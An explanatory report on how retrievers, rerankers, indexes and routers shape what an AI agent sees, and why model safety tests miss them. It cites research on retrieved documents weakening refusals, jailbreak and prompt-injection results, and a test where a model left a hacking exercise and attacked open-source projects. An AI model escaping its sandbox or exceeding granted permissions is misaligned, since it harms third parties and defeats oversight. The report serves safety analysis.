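# Oversight of retrievers, rerankers, indexes and routers in AI agent pipelines

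## Which parts of an agent pipeline are not the language model, and what do they decide?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as answering questions from a company's files or changing a setting in someone's account. The language model, which is what people usually mean by "the AI", writes the answer or picks the action. In most working products, other software fetches documents for the model and shortens the list of tools it can use. Often, this software also chooses which of several language models gets the request.

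An agent pipeline is the whole chain from the incoming request to the final answer or action. The assistant model is the language model that answers or acts, and it is the part that receives safety training and safety tests. Selection components are the parts that choose what the assistant model sees or which model runs. The four common kinds are retrievers, vector indexes, rerankers and routers.

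Much of this machinery comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves documents and adds them to the language model's input before it answers. The documents supply information the model lacks, such as events after its training ended or a firm's internal files, which are seldom in the training data. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words, combined a search over those passages with a text-generating model, and showed that replacing the collection updated the system's knowledge.

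Early systems of this kind ran a fixed sequence of steps. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system in which the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often. But the stages underneath stay the same, so the retriever still determines what comes back even when the agent writes its own query.

### One request from start to finish

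A hypothetical but ordinary help-desk agent serves a company's staff. It has 40,000 passages from manuals and policies, 300 tools (small functions for tasks such as resetting a password or opening a repair ticket) and two language models, one small and cheap, the other large and expensive. An employee writes, "I lost my phone, so I can't get the login code. Can you turn off two-step login for me?"

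The router reads the request first and chooses the small or the large model to handle it. An embedding model then turns the request into a list of numbers, and a search of the index finds the 50 passages whose stored lists are closest to it. The reranker reads each passage together with the request and reorders the 50, and the software keeps the top five. A similar search narrows the 300 tools to five. The assistant model then receives the request, the five passages and the five tool descriptions, and it writes a reply or calls a tool, perhaps the one that switches off two-step login.

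Retrieving 50 candidates and keeping five is realistic. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which describes a system for matching social media claims to scientific papers, tried lists of 20 to 100 candidates and settled on 50, with a final list of five, although the number of candidates made little difference. With those figures, the help desk's assistant model reads one passage in 8,000 and one tool description in 60.

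### Embeddings, the index and the cut at k

The first selection happens when the index is built, before any query arrives. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes how software splits each document into chunks, runs each chunk through an encoder, stores the resulting numbers with the text, and arranges the numbers for fast search. The list of numbers for each chunk is its embedding, designed so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. The arranged collection of embeddings is the vector index.

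The way a document is split into chunks can determine which passages a search can find. Tang and colleagues point out that a fixed-length window can cut a text mid-thought, so that the embedding reflects only a fragment. If one chunk ends with "before turning off two-step login" and the next begins with "confirm the caller's identity", both may score poorly for the employee's request.

A typical embedding has 1,024 numbers, the default for most of the current models listed in Anthropic's *Embeddings* guide. At four bytes a number, the embeddings of the help desk's 40,000 passages take up about 164 megabytes, and a computer can compare a request with all of them. Lewis and colleagues had 21 million passages and used an approximate search, which is fast because it skips most of the comparisons but can miss a passage that is among the nearest.

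The retriever is the part that finds the candidates. Its usual scoring rule is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For a request q and a passage d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. A score of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Many embedding models output vectors already scaled to length 1. If every vector has that length, the division changes nothing, and the sum of products alone gives the same ranking.

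In a simplified two-dimensional example, suppose the employee's request has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the collection holds four passages, each with a vector of length 1.

| Passage | Subject | Vector | Cosine with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | How to turn off two-step login | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| B | Setting up login codes on a new phone | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.936 |
| C | Confirming a caller's identity before any change to login security | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |
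| D | Ordering printer toner | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

For passage A, the sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the other sums are calculated the same way. Suppose the pipeline then sends only the k highest-ranked items to the assistant model, a cut called top-k. With k = 2, the model receives passages A and B but not passage C, which contains the rule about checking who is asking.

The assistant model now has correct instructions for turning off two-step login, probably a tool that does it, and no sign that a condition applies. In the simplest design, retrieval adds only the text of the chosen passages to the model's input. Lewis and colleagues, for example, joined the question and the passage end to end. The input doesn't include rejected passages or scores, so the model has no way to tell that C existed. A cautious model may still ask for proof of identity because of its general training,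 but it can't apply the company's own rule, which is missing from its input.

A score of 0.80 is not low, but a cutoff by rank doesn't take into account how close an excluded passage came or what it was about. With k = 3, passage C would have gone through, but every request would have had a longer input, and most would have included more irrelevant text. Somebody has to pick k, usually by measuring accuracy on a set of practice questions, as Lewis and colleagues did.

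Some retrievers don't use embeddings. BM25, the best-known older method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. It takes little compute and is still hard to beat on some tasks, but it misses paraphrases, so a request about a "lost phone" may not match a policy on "missing devices".

Tool search often works this way. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, for developers who build on its Claude models, offers BM25 and pattern-matching searches over tools' names, descriptions and arguments, and returns up to five matches by default. Developers can use embedding search instead, as *Tool search with embeddings* (Keetay, 2025) demonstrates. Tool search is used partly to save space in the model's context and partly to improve accuracy. Anthropic says Claude starts to choose tools less accurately when 30 to 50 are available. In internal tests described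 on Anthropic's engineering blog, tool search raised the accuracy of one Claude model, Opus 4.5, from 79.5% to 88.1%.

So a help desk with 300 tools has good reason to hide most of them from the assistant model. In Anthropic's design, the model writes the search query and can search again, so it has a better chance of finding a missing tool than it had of finding passage C. But it needs some reason to search, and a search that matches nothing returns an empty list with no error message. The built-in searches match on wording alone, so they select a tool that deletes an account on the same basis as one that looks up an address.

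### A second reading by the reranker

The retriever never reads the request and the passage together. It compares two lists of numbers computed separately, and the passage's list may be months old. A reranker takes the retriever's candidates and scores each one again by reading both texts at once. If E stands for the encoder, the difference looks like this:

retriever: s(q, d) = cos(E(q), E(d))

reranker: r(q, d) = f(q, d)

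Here f is a neural network, called a cross-encoder, that takes the request and the passage as one joined text. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) explains that this makes the relevance estimate more accurate, because every word of the request can interact with every word of the passage. In the example, a reranker could match a policy on identity checks to a request from somebody who has lost a phone and wants login security switched off, and so move passage C above passage B.

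The joint score is too slow to compute for every passage. Passage embeddings need computing only once, but the joint score needs a new run of the network for every pair of request and passage, so the computation grows with the number of pairs, as *RAGSmith* (2025) notes. Without a retriever to select passages first, the help desk would need 40,000 runs per request instead of 50.

The two-stage design is older than current agents. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) took about 1,000 candidate passages from BM25 and used BERT, a language model that reads text but does not hold conversations, to estimate the probability that each was relevant. The best ten or fifty would then go to the component that produces answers. On a large set of real search queries, the system scored 35.8 on a measure of how high the first relevant passage ranked, compared with 28.1 for the best earlier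 system.

A reranker can only reorder the passages it receives. If passage C comes 51st in the help desk's first search, the reranker never receives it, however well it would have scored. Nogueira and Cho mention the same problem in their data, where some relevant passages might not be among the 1,000 retrieved.

Adding a reranker as a second stage is not always worthwhile either. Lewis and colleagues achieved the best results at the time on several question-answering tests without one. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), on search in specialist Greek texts, found that a reranker adapted to the material beat the off-the-shelf version it came from by 0.029 on a ranking measure where the first stage alone scored about 0.82. The paper also calls for comparing any reranker with having none, since otherwise nobody can tell whether it helps.

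### How a router picks the model

A router decides which of several language models handles a request. The plainest version has two models and one threshold. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, train a predictor that estimates, from the request alone, the probability that the stronger model would give the better answer. The rule is then:

send q to the strong model if P(strong wins | q) ≥ α, otherwise to the weak one

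If the predictor gives the employee's request a score of 0.35 and the help desk has set the threshold α at 0.5, the small model answers. Raising α saves money by sending more requests to the small model. The predictor's training data came mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply.

Amazon's router for Bedrock, its service for renting models, can choose among more than two models. *IPR* (Feng, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the router predicts the quality of each model's answer from the prompt, drops the models that fall too far below the best prediction, and picks the cheapest of the rest. The customer sets the tolerance τ, and apart from a small safety margin, the threshold is (1 − τ) times the best predicted quality. Changing τ can therefore change which model answers the same request. If the router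 predicts 0.90 for the help desk's large model and 0.84 for the small one, a τ of 0.10 puts the threshold at 0.81 and the router picks the small model. A τ of 0.05 raises the threshold to 0.855, and the router picks the large model.

These are forecasts, and they are wrong fairly often. The version Amazon put into production identified the best model for about 73% of test prompts. It still cut costs by 43.9% within the Claude family, with about the same average quality as the strongest model, because many requests are easy enough for either model.

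The help desk's router also works early, before the search has found anything, so a two-sentence message about a login looks simple even when a policy the router has not read makes it hard. Deployed routers can read more than the message, and Microsoft describes one that also reads the system instructions, the tool definitions and the earlier conversation. When a router chooses badly, the user still gets an answer, and Tang and colleagues observe that the loss appears as a weaker answer "with no trace of where it was lost".

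Some systems, called cascades, send a request to the cheapest model first, score its reply, and move up to a more expensive model if the score is too low. This bases the choice of model on actual replies rather than predictions of how well each model will do, but hard requests take longer because several models may run.

### What the parts learn, and who supplies them

Developers train retrievers and rerankers to score passages by relevance. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba trained a widely available family of both. The retriever is given a request, a passage that fits it and others that do not, and training raises the similarity of the fitting pair relative to the rest. A larger language model wrote most of the examples, about 150 million pairs, and the developers kept about 12 million of the better ones for a second round. The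 reranker learns to answer "yes" to relevant passages and "no" to the others, and its score is the weight it puts on "yes" relative to "no". Neither training objective measures whether a passage is true, up to date or safe to act on.

Retrievers can also be trained without relevance labels, which mark the passages a search should find. Lewis and colleagues trained the part of their retriever that encodes the query on whether the final answer was correct. This rewards searches that lead to correct answers, but it doesn't reward any other quality of the answer.

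Routers learn a trade between answer quality and price. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, write the common goal as the expected value of

perf(y | q) − λ · c

where perf is the quality of answer y to request q, c is what the answer cost, and λ sets how much quality a unit of money is worth. Quality here means accuracy on test questions or a grade from a judging model. By that yardstick routers earn their place: across 18 candidate models, learned routers did 14.6% better than the best single model, and always choosing the largest model cost the most for mediocre results. The yardstick itself is narrow. *RouteJudge* (2026) points out that the usual test counts a router as good if the model it picks scores well on a fixed benchmark, which need not match what users would have preferred.

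The language model and the other components often come from different companies. Anthropic has no embedding model of its own and names as one provider Voyage AI, a part of the database company MongoDB that also sells rerankers. Routers tend to come from cloud platforms. Microsoft says its platform makes the routing decisions, while the customer picks a mode (balanced, quality or cost) and a list of permitted models. In balanced mode, Microsoft says, the router considers models whose expected quality is within a small range of the best, for example 1 to 2%. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers set the acceptable quality gap and a fallback model, but its router can't adjust to how well a particular application performs and is optimised only for English.

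The help desk might therefore use a router from its cloud provider, an embedding model and a reranker from a search vendor, and assistant models from an AI laboratory. These components work with documents and tool descriptions that the help desk's own staff wrote. The company chose k and the thresholds, so no single supplier designed the whole pipeline that lost passage C.

### Where the term "non-language-model" stops fitting

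Many modern retrievers and rerankers started out as language models, so calling these parts "non-language-model" is convenient but not quite accurate. Zhang and colleagues built both of theirs from Qwen3, a general-purpose model family. Their retriever uses the values in the network's last layer at the end of the text as the embedding, and doesn't generate a reply. One of the routers in *RouteLLM* is a version of Meta's Llama 3 that outputs a probability. Microsoft describes its own router inconsistently, as a trained language model on one page and as not a large language model on another.

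These networks are best distinguished from the language model by their job. They are trained to produce scores, and they don't hold conversations or refuse requests. The exceptions are some rerankers, described in *E2Rank* (2025), that are general language models. They receive the whole candidate list in a prompt and write out a new order. Such a model may have had ordinary safety training, but in the pipeline it still acts as a selection component.

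In this report, "router" does not include the layer of that name inside many large language models. In these mixture-of-experts models, the layer sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many internal sub-networks and merges the results. It is part of the assistant model, so developers train it with the rest of the network, and any test of the model runs it too. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this layer from routers that send a whole request to one model or another. Usage varies, however. *ScoutRoute* (2026) has "mixture-of-experts routing" in its title but chooses among independently trained language models, so it is a router in this report's sense.

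## Why do safety training and model tests not cover these parts?

Even if the help desk's assistant model refuses every dangerous request in its maker's tests, a stranger posing as an employee may still get two-step login switched off without an identity check because the search left out passage C. The model's maker can't test for this gap because it has no access to the help desk's index.

One line of probability shows where the gap lies. Let q be the request, m the assistant model that handles it, and C the context, meaning everything the pipeline puts in the model's input besides the request. Then:

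Pr(harm | q) = Σ Pr(m, C | q) × Pr(harm | m, q, C)

The sum runs over every combination of model and context that the pipeline could select. The first factor is how often the pipeline selects a given combination for this request. The second is how often that model causes harm given that request and context. Safety training and model-level evaluation address the second factor, while the selection components largely determine the first.

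### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose one model handles every request, and it does harm in 1% of requests with ordinary context and 40% of requests with bad context, such as context that is missing a safety rule. If 0.1% of requests get bad context, the overall rate of harm is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40%, or about 1.04%.

| Requests with bad context | Total harm rate | Share of the harm that comes from bad context |
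|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.04% | 4% |
| 1% | 1.39% | 29% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 82% |

The model is the same in all three rows, and a tester who supplies only ordinary context would measure 1% every time.

Suppose more safety training cuts the harm rate with ordinary context from 1% to 0.1% but leaves the rate with bad context at 40%. If 10% of requests get bad context, the total harm rate falls only from 4.9% to 4.09%. Keeping the original model but improving the retriever until just 1% of requests get bad context would lower the total from 4.9% to 1.39%.

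These results depend on the difference between the two harm rates. If b is the share of requests with bad context, the total harm rate is 1% + b × (40% − 1%). If a model did harm equally often with good and bad context, the term in brackets would be zero, and poor selection would make answers less useful but no more dangerous. The argument therefore depends on evidence that real models behave differently when the context changes.

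The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. With a fixed index and settings, a retriever normally returns the same passages for the same request. If 0.1% of requests get bad context, the failures are therefore probably concentrated in a few questions, such as the one about the lost phone, that get bad context whenever anybody asks them, rather than spread evenly across employees.

### What training and testing reach

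In safety training, developers give the model requests, grade its answers and adjust its internal numbers to make better-graded answers more likely. This doesn't change the retriever, the index, the value of k or the router's threshold. A developer could extend the training to some of these parts, for example by adding a safety grade to the signal that Lewis and colleagues used to train their query encoder. But that would require control of both the model and the retriever, which come from different companies at the help desk.

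A model-level evaluation has a similar limit, because the tester supplies the input. What it measures is:

Σ T(C | q) × Pr(harm | m, q, C)

T is how often the tester chose each context. The test result predicts the deployed system's harm rate if the tester's contexts resemble the pipeline's, or if context has little effect on the model's behavior. A laboratory testing a general-purpose model can't match the contexts of thousands of customers' pipelines, so in practice it relies on context having little effect.

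If an agent writes its own searches, training can also affect the first factor, though only through the query. For example, a model trained to look for identity rules before it changes an account would be more likely to find passage C.

### The GPT-5 system card

A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is a useful case because it covers a version of ChatGPT with a router at the front, which chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. When a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over.

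OpenAI reported its safety results separately for each model. One test added known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, to requests the model should refuse. The table gives the share of unsafe answers. The last column is hypothetical and assumes the router sends a random half of the prompts to each model.

| Type of request | Reasoning model | Fast model | Whole system with a 50/50 split |
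|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% | 3.55% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% | 2.65% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% | 1.15% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% | 1.90% |

These prompts are hostile by design, so the rates are far from those of everyday use. Still, if the prompts were split at random, the whole system's rate for non-violent crime could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.6%, depending on the share sent to the fast model, which the card doesn't report.

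The router's choice could also affect which safeguards applied. OpenAI describes a two-stage monitor for dangerous biology that covered all traffic to the reasoning model and its smaller version. The card doesn't make that claim about the fast model, presumably because OpenAI had taken the precaution of classing the reasoning model as highly capable in biology.

The card mentions the router only in its introduction and gives no test results for it. Readers can't tell how often the router sent a risky request to the model more likely to answer it, or whether that changed as training continued. Measuring this looks feasible, since OpenAI published similar figures for another small component, the fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology in the first stage of the biology monitor. The classifier caught 96% of biology conversations, and about 74% of the conversations it flagged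 were about biology.

The published safety results cover the two models and the safeguards around them, but not the router that chose between the models. OpenAI may have tested the router privately, since a system card is a summary and the company already measures correctness to train the router.

### Later system cards

The next updates followed the same pattern. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model on a set of difficult conversations with people who showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. This large gain in the second factor came from work on the model.

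OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) mentions that an "Auto" setting would continue to route each query to the best-suited model, but its scores are for the Instant and Thinking models. It also names routing to "specific safer models" as a possible extra safeguard, which would make the router itself a safety control. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), on GPT-5.2, groups its tests under the heading "Baseline Model Safety Evaluations".

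In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote that results in system cards come from offline evaluations unless noted. The GPT-5 card defines an offline evaluation as one that gives the model a fixed set of messages prepared in advance. In the terms used above, the tester fixes T before the test begins.

By September 2026, the cards covered much more than the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports its main safety benchmarks "on the model without system-level safeguards". This is reasonable because safeguards could hide a weakness in the model. But OpenAI also scores the monitors that look for misuse, and a second model called Auto-review that can block an agent's risky commands. An appendix reports tests of "dots", always-on agents built on Astra, inside the software that runs them.

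OpenAI doesn't appear to give retrievers and routers a safety score comparable to those for the monitors and Auto-review, which are built to catch harm. Retrievers and routers have a different purpose, but their outputs affect what those systems have to catch.

Anthropic has published at least one result that includes a change of model. A review by Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 on coding with its safety fallback switched on. In 20.9% of the trials on one coding benchmark, the system switched to another model, Opus 4.8, partway through the task after a safety refusal. The scores measure coding ability rather than safety, but they describe the system that customers use, including the switch. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later system card, describes those two products as the same model, with classifiers added to Fable.

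### Can a robust model make up for bad selection?

If an assistant model behaves safely whatever context it receives, the selection components matter much less for safety. There is good evidence that newer models do this better. OpenAI tested several models in simulated workplaces, with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. Leaving out the policy raised the rate of unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, from 8.0% to 18.8% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.0% to 3.4% for the newer Astra.

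Astra also does better against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent will read. In OpenAI's tests, it resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan ran a harder test with 1,810 selected attacks and 15 attempts at each scenario. The estimated chance that at least one attempt would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Model-level evaluation therefore does cover bad context, but these tests measure how the model responds to a planted instruction, not how often a particular retriever would deliver one.

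A planted instruction or a plainly unavailable search tool gives a model something to detect. When OpenAI set tasks that needed an unavailable search tool, Astra's final answer omitted the problem 1.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the help desk's search works normally, and its results give no sign that a rule is missing.

One experiment in the Astra card comes closer to this case. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%), and its actions included attacks on open-source software projects. When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

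The testers wrote the rules, so the test didn't involve a retriever. Astra also often considered that the exercise might be simulated, which makes the result harder to interpret. But the result suggests that even a robust model can depend heavily on one piece of context. If a retriever dropped the explicit rule in 5% of such tasks, the overall rate would be 0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 12.0%, or about 1%, which is more than double the 0.4% measured with the rule in place.

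For the same model, missing instructions raised the rate of bad outcomes by 0.4 points in one setting and by 11.6 in another, so a developer can't assume the difference will be small in a new setting. Comparing a model's refusals with and without retrieved documents measures the difference more directly.

Robustness also differs between models, and a router may pick a model other than the one tested. OpenAI reports that, against one set of jailbreaks on high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% of requests, GPT-6 Sol 85.8% and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three, 73.8%. A customer whose router sends easy-looking requests to Luna can't rely on Astra's score for those requests.

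### Testing the whole product

Testers can also send requests to the finished product and grade the results. This black-box test runs every component, so it estimates the total harm rate directly, and testers don't need to know how the pipeline works.

Developers already do some testing beyond the model itself. For GPT-5, OpenAI employed more than 400 outside testers and experts for over 5,000 hours of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Some of this work took place in the final product. Two groups spent two weeks testing ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as email. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable, and OpenAI changed its safeguards and its handling of connectors before release.

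Tests of the whole system can also show effects that short tests miss. In tests with dots, OpenAI placed a series of other tasks between the first and the last, and the limits on what the agent was allowed to do often changed without announcement. When the number of tasks in between rose from five to ten, the share of runs with moderate violations rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. But the surrounding software doesn't always make much difference. When OpenAI ran Astra in two agent systems, the overall rate of severe misbehaviour was similarly low in both, at 0.84% for dots.

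Rare contexts are hard to find this way. In the invented example where 0.1% of requests have bad context, that context leads to harm in only 0.04% of all requests. A tester who samples at random would need about 7,500 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. Those requests would also produce about 75 harmful answers from ordinary context, and nothing in the answers would show which came from bad context. OpenAI had this problem in practice when it compared GPT-5.1 with earlier models on live traffic. Bad responses in sensitive conversations were so rare, and the trials so small, that the estimates had wide error bars.

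Testers who deliberately look for failures find more of them than random sampling does. But they have to guess which questions will fail, and that depends on the documents in the collection, so a laboratory that tests its own chatbot learns little about failures involving the help desk's 40,000 passages.

A test also covers the pipeline only as it was on the day of the test. OpenAI kept training its router after publishing the system card, and the help desk's index changes whenever someone edits a policy. Repeating the test helps if it is done often enough, or at least after every important change.

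Developers can get a much better sample of realistic contexts by replaying past work than by inventing prompts. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, kept each earlier conversation fixed and had a new model produce the last turn. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But because the earlier conversations were fixed and another language model simulated the replies from tools, the method doesn't test how a live retriever or router would choose.

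Finally, a black-box test shows that something failed but not why. If the help desk switches off two-step login for a stranger, the software may have split the identity rule across two chunks, or k may have been too small. The reranker may have put the rule in sixth place, the router may have chosen a model that couldn't handle the request, or the model may have received the rule and didn't follow it. All of these can produce the same reply. More safety training is the obvious remedy only in the last case. To identify that case, an investigator needs a trace, which is a record of what each part received, scored, chose and passed on.

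## Does retrieval weaken a model's refusals?

A trace shows which documents reached the assistant model, but not whether those documents made an unsafe answer more likely. Researchers test this by giving models harmful requests with and without retrieved documents and comparing the answers.

A pipeline could stop a harmful request at the retriever, which could return no documents, or at the assistant model, which could refuse to answer. The retrievers tested so far don't refuse harmful requests. Retrieved documents can weaken the assistant model's refusals, but how much depends on the model and on what the documents contain.

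### Retrievers given harmful requests

BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, tested six retrievers on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a common test set for refusals. They had a language model with weak safeguards write a passage answering each request, then mixed these passages with Wikipedia text. The last column of the table shows how the same retrievers performed on a set of harmless questions.

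| Retriever | Matching harmful passage ranked first | Any harmful passage ranked first | Relevant passage ranked first, harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 15.96% | 43.08% | 44.52% |
| Promptriever | 49.23% | 99.42% | 50.22% |
| Contriever | 50.19% | 90.77% | 40.58% |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.69% | 93.85% | 62.66% |
| NV-Embed | 59.04% | 97.50% | 59.61% |
| LLM2Vec | 61.35% | 99.04% | 50.91% |

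Four of the six retrievers ranked the exact matching passage first for more than half of the requests, and Promptriever did so for nearly half. DPR did so much less often, but it still ranked some harmful passage first 43% of the time, so its lower score doesn't show that it avoids harmful passages.

LLM2Vec and Promptriever are built on language models that had safety training, but very little of it carried over. This makes sense, since a retriever produces scores and can't write a refusal.

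The researchers then gave the retrieved passages to three safety-trained assistant models, and all three gave harmful answers more often. When Llama-3-8B received ten passages chosen by NV-Embed, an automated judge flagged 67.12% of its answers as harmful.

The collection was unusually dangerous because it contained a ready-made answer to every harmful request. BehnamGhader and colleagues acknowledge that retrievers may also match machine-written passages more easily. The experiment therefore shows that retrievers don't filter out harmful material, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary company's index would supply such material.

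### Why a relevance objective gives no reason to refuse

For one fitting passage and one unrelated passage, a common way to write a retriever's training penalty is:

loss = −ln [ exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) ]

Here s₁ is the score of the fitting passage and s₂ is the score of the unrelated one. Training adjusts the retriever to reduce the loss.

Suppose the training data pairs a harmful request with a passage that answers it. A retriever that scores this passage 4 and an unrelated passage 0 has a loss of about 0.02. A safer retriever that reversed the two scores would have a loss of about 4.02, and training would push it back towards the harmful passage. Real training data may contain few such pairs, but the retriever learns to match requests with passages in general, and the loss formula does not treat harmful requests differently.

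A retriever that scored every passage near zero would still return k of them, because a top-k cutoff selects passages by rank. Low scores therefore wouldn't amount to a refusal either. To decline a request, the pipeline would also need a minimum score, a classifier that blocks the request, or something similar.

The assistant model would also have to act on the refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested this with harmless trivia questions after removing the answers from the index. The search tool returned a short message that it had found nothing reliable. Across two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, it rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, because these models answered from memory instead.

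A harmful question would also give those models a safety reason to stop, so they might behave differently. Still, blocking a search can't remove dangerous knowledge the assistant model already has.

### More unsafe answers, even with safe documents

If retrievers return whatever is relevant, one precaution is to keep harmful material out of the collection. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether that is enough by putting 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five best-matching Wikipedia paragraphs. An automated judge, Llama Guard 2, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

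Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently when given retrieved documents, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Yet for 94.7% of the questions, the retrieved documents contained no harmful answer. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
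| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents were more harmful when they appeared, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5%, or about 9.2%, and safe documents account for about four-fifths of it. The last two columns also cover somewhat different questions, since most of the unsafe documents were about malware.

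Gemma-7B only looks like an exception because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions, while most of the other models refused less than 2%.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that the model gave when the retrieved documents were safe, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model repurposed the material, for example by using a page on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases it added harmful details from memory, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that a request to summarise sources doesn't resemble the situations in which the model learned to refuse.

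Adding documents also changed the instructions from answering the question to answering it from the documents, so some of the increase could come from the new instructions.

### Agents that run their own searches

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found a similar decline in refusals among agents that could decide whether to search. On 200 unsafe prompts, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of the time without search, 85% with Wikipedia, and 85% or 89% with the web, depending on the agent software. On a set of harmful web tasks, its refusal rate fell from 75% without search to 68% with Wikipedia and to 57% or 63% with the web.

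Refusals also fell in larger models, but by less. On the web tasks, the Wikipedia agent lowered refusals from 82% to 24% for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and from 91% to 70% for one with 27 billion.

Fewer refusals don't always mean more harm. OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent that can use websites, refused 79% of the unsafe prompts, while a model without tools refused 97%. But Operator's average safety score was only slightly lower, at 4.56 out of 5 compared with 4.95, so many of the answers it gave instead of refusing were probably harmless. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because Operator has many other abilities.

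In a further test on a small Llama model, a single retrieved document caused most of the decline. Retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds of searching increased the decline only slightly, and more accurate searches made little difference. Yu and colleagues concluded that the decline was largely independent of the documents' content, and that the presence of retrieved text was enough to cause it.

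The experiment couldn't quite establish that refusals weaken regardless of what text is retrieved. The agents searched for material related to the harmful request, so even inaccurate searches probably returned something on or near the topic. Testing this claim requires documents on unrelated subjects.

### Separating the answer from the topic

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran that test in September 2026. They removed the retriever from the experiment and chose the documents themselves, so that a poor search couldn't make a model look safe. Each of 346 harmful questions appeared in four conditions:

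- **No documents:** the model answered from its own knowledge.
- **Answer included:** the model received one Wikipedia article containing all or part of the harmful answer.
- **On topic:** it received related articles, usually three, without the answer.
- **Random:** it received harmless articles on unrelated subjects, again usually three.

The questions covered 20 kinds of harm, including violence, fraud, weapons and self-harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4.1-mini checked that the on-topic articles didn't contain the answer. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters produced 6,920 answers in total.

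The researchers measured accuracy and harm separately. For accuracy, Claude Opus 4.7 compared each answer with a reference answer, and it agreed with human graders on 95 or 96 of 100 examples. An accurate answer here means the user got the specific dangerous information. The first column of figures comes from a different set of harmless questions and shows how well each model uses a document when it has no reason to refuse.

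| Model | Harmless, answer included | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, answer included | Harmful, on topic | Harmful, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8% | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 84.4% | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
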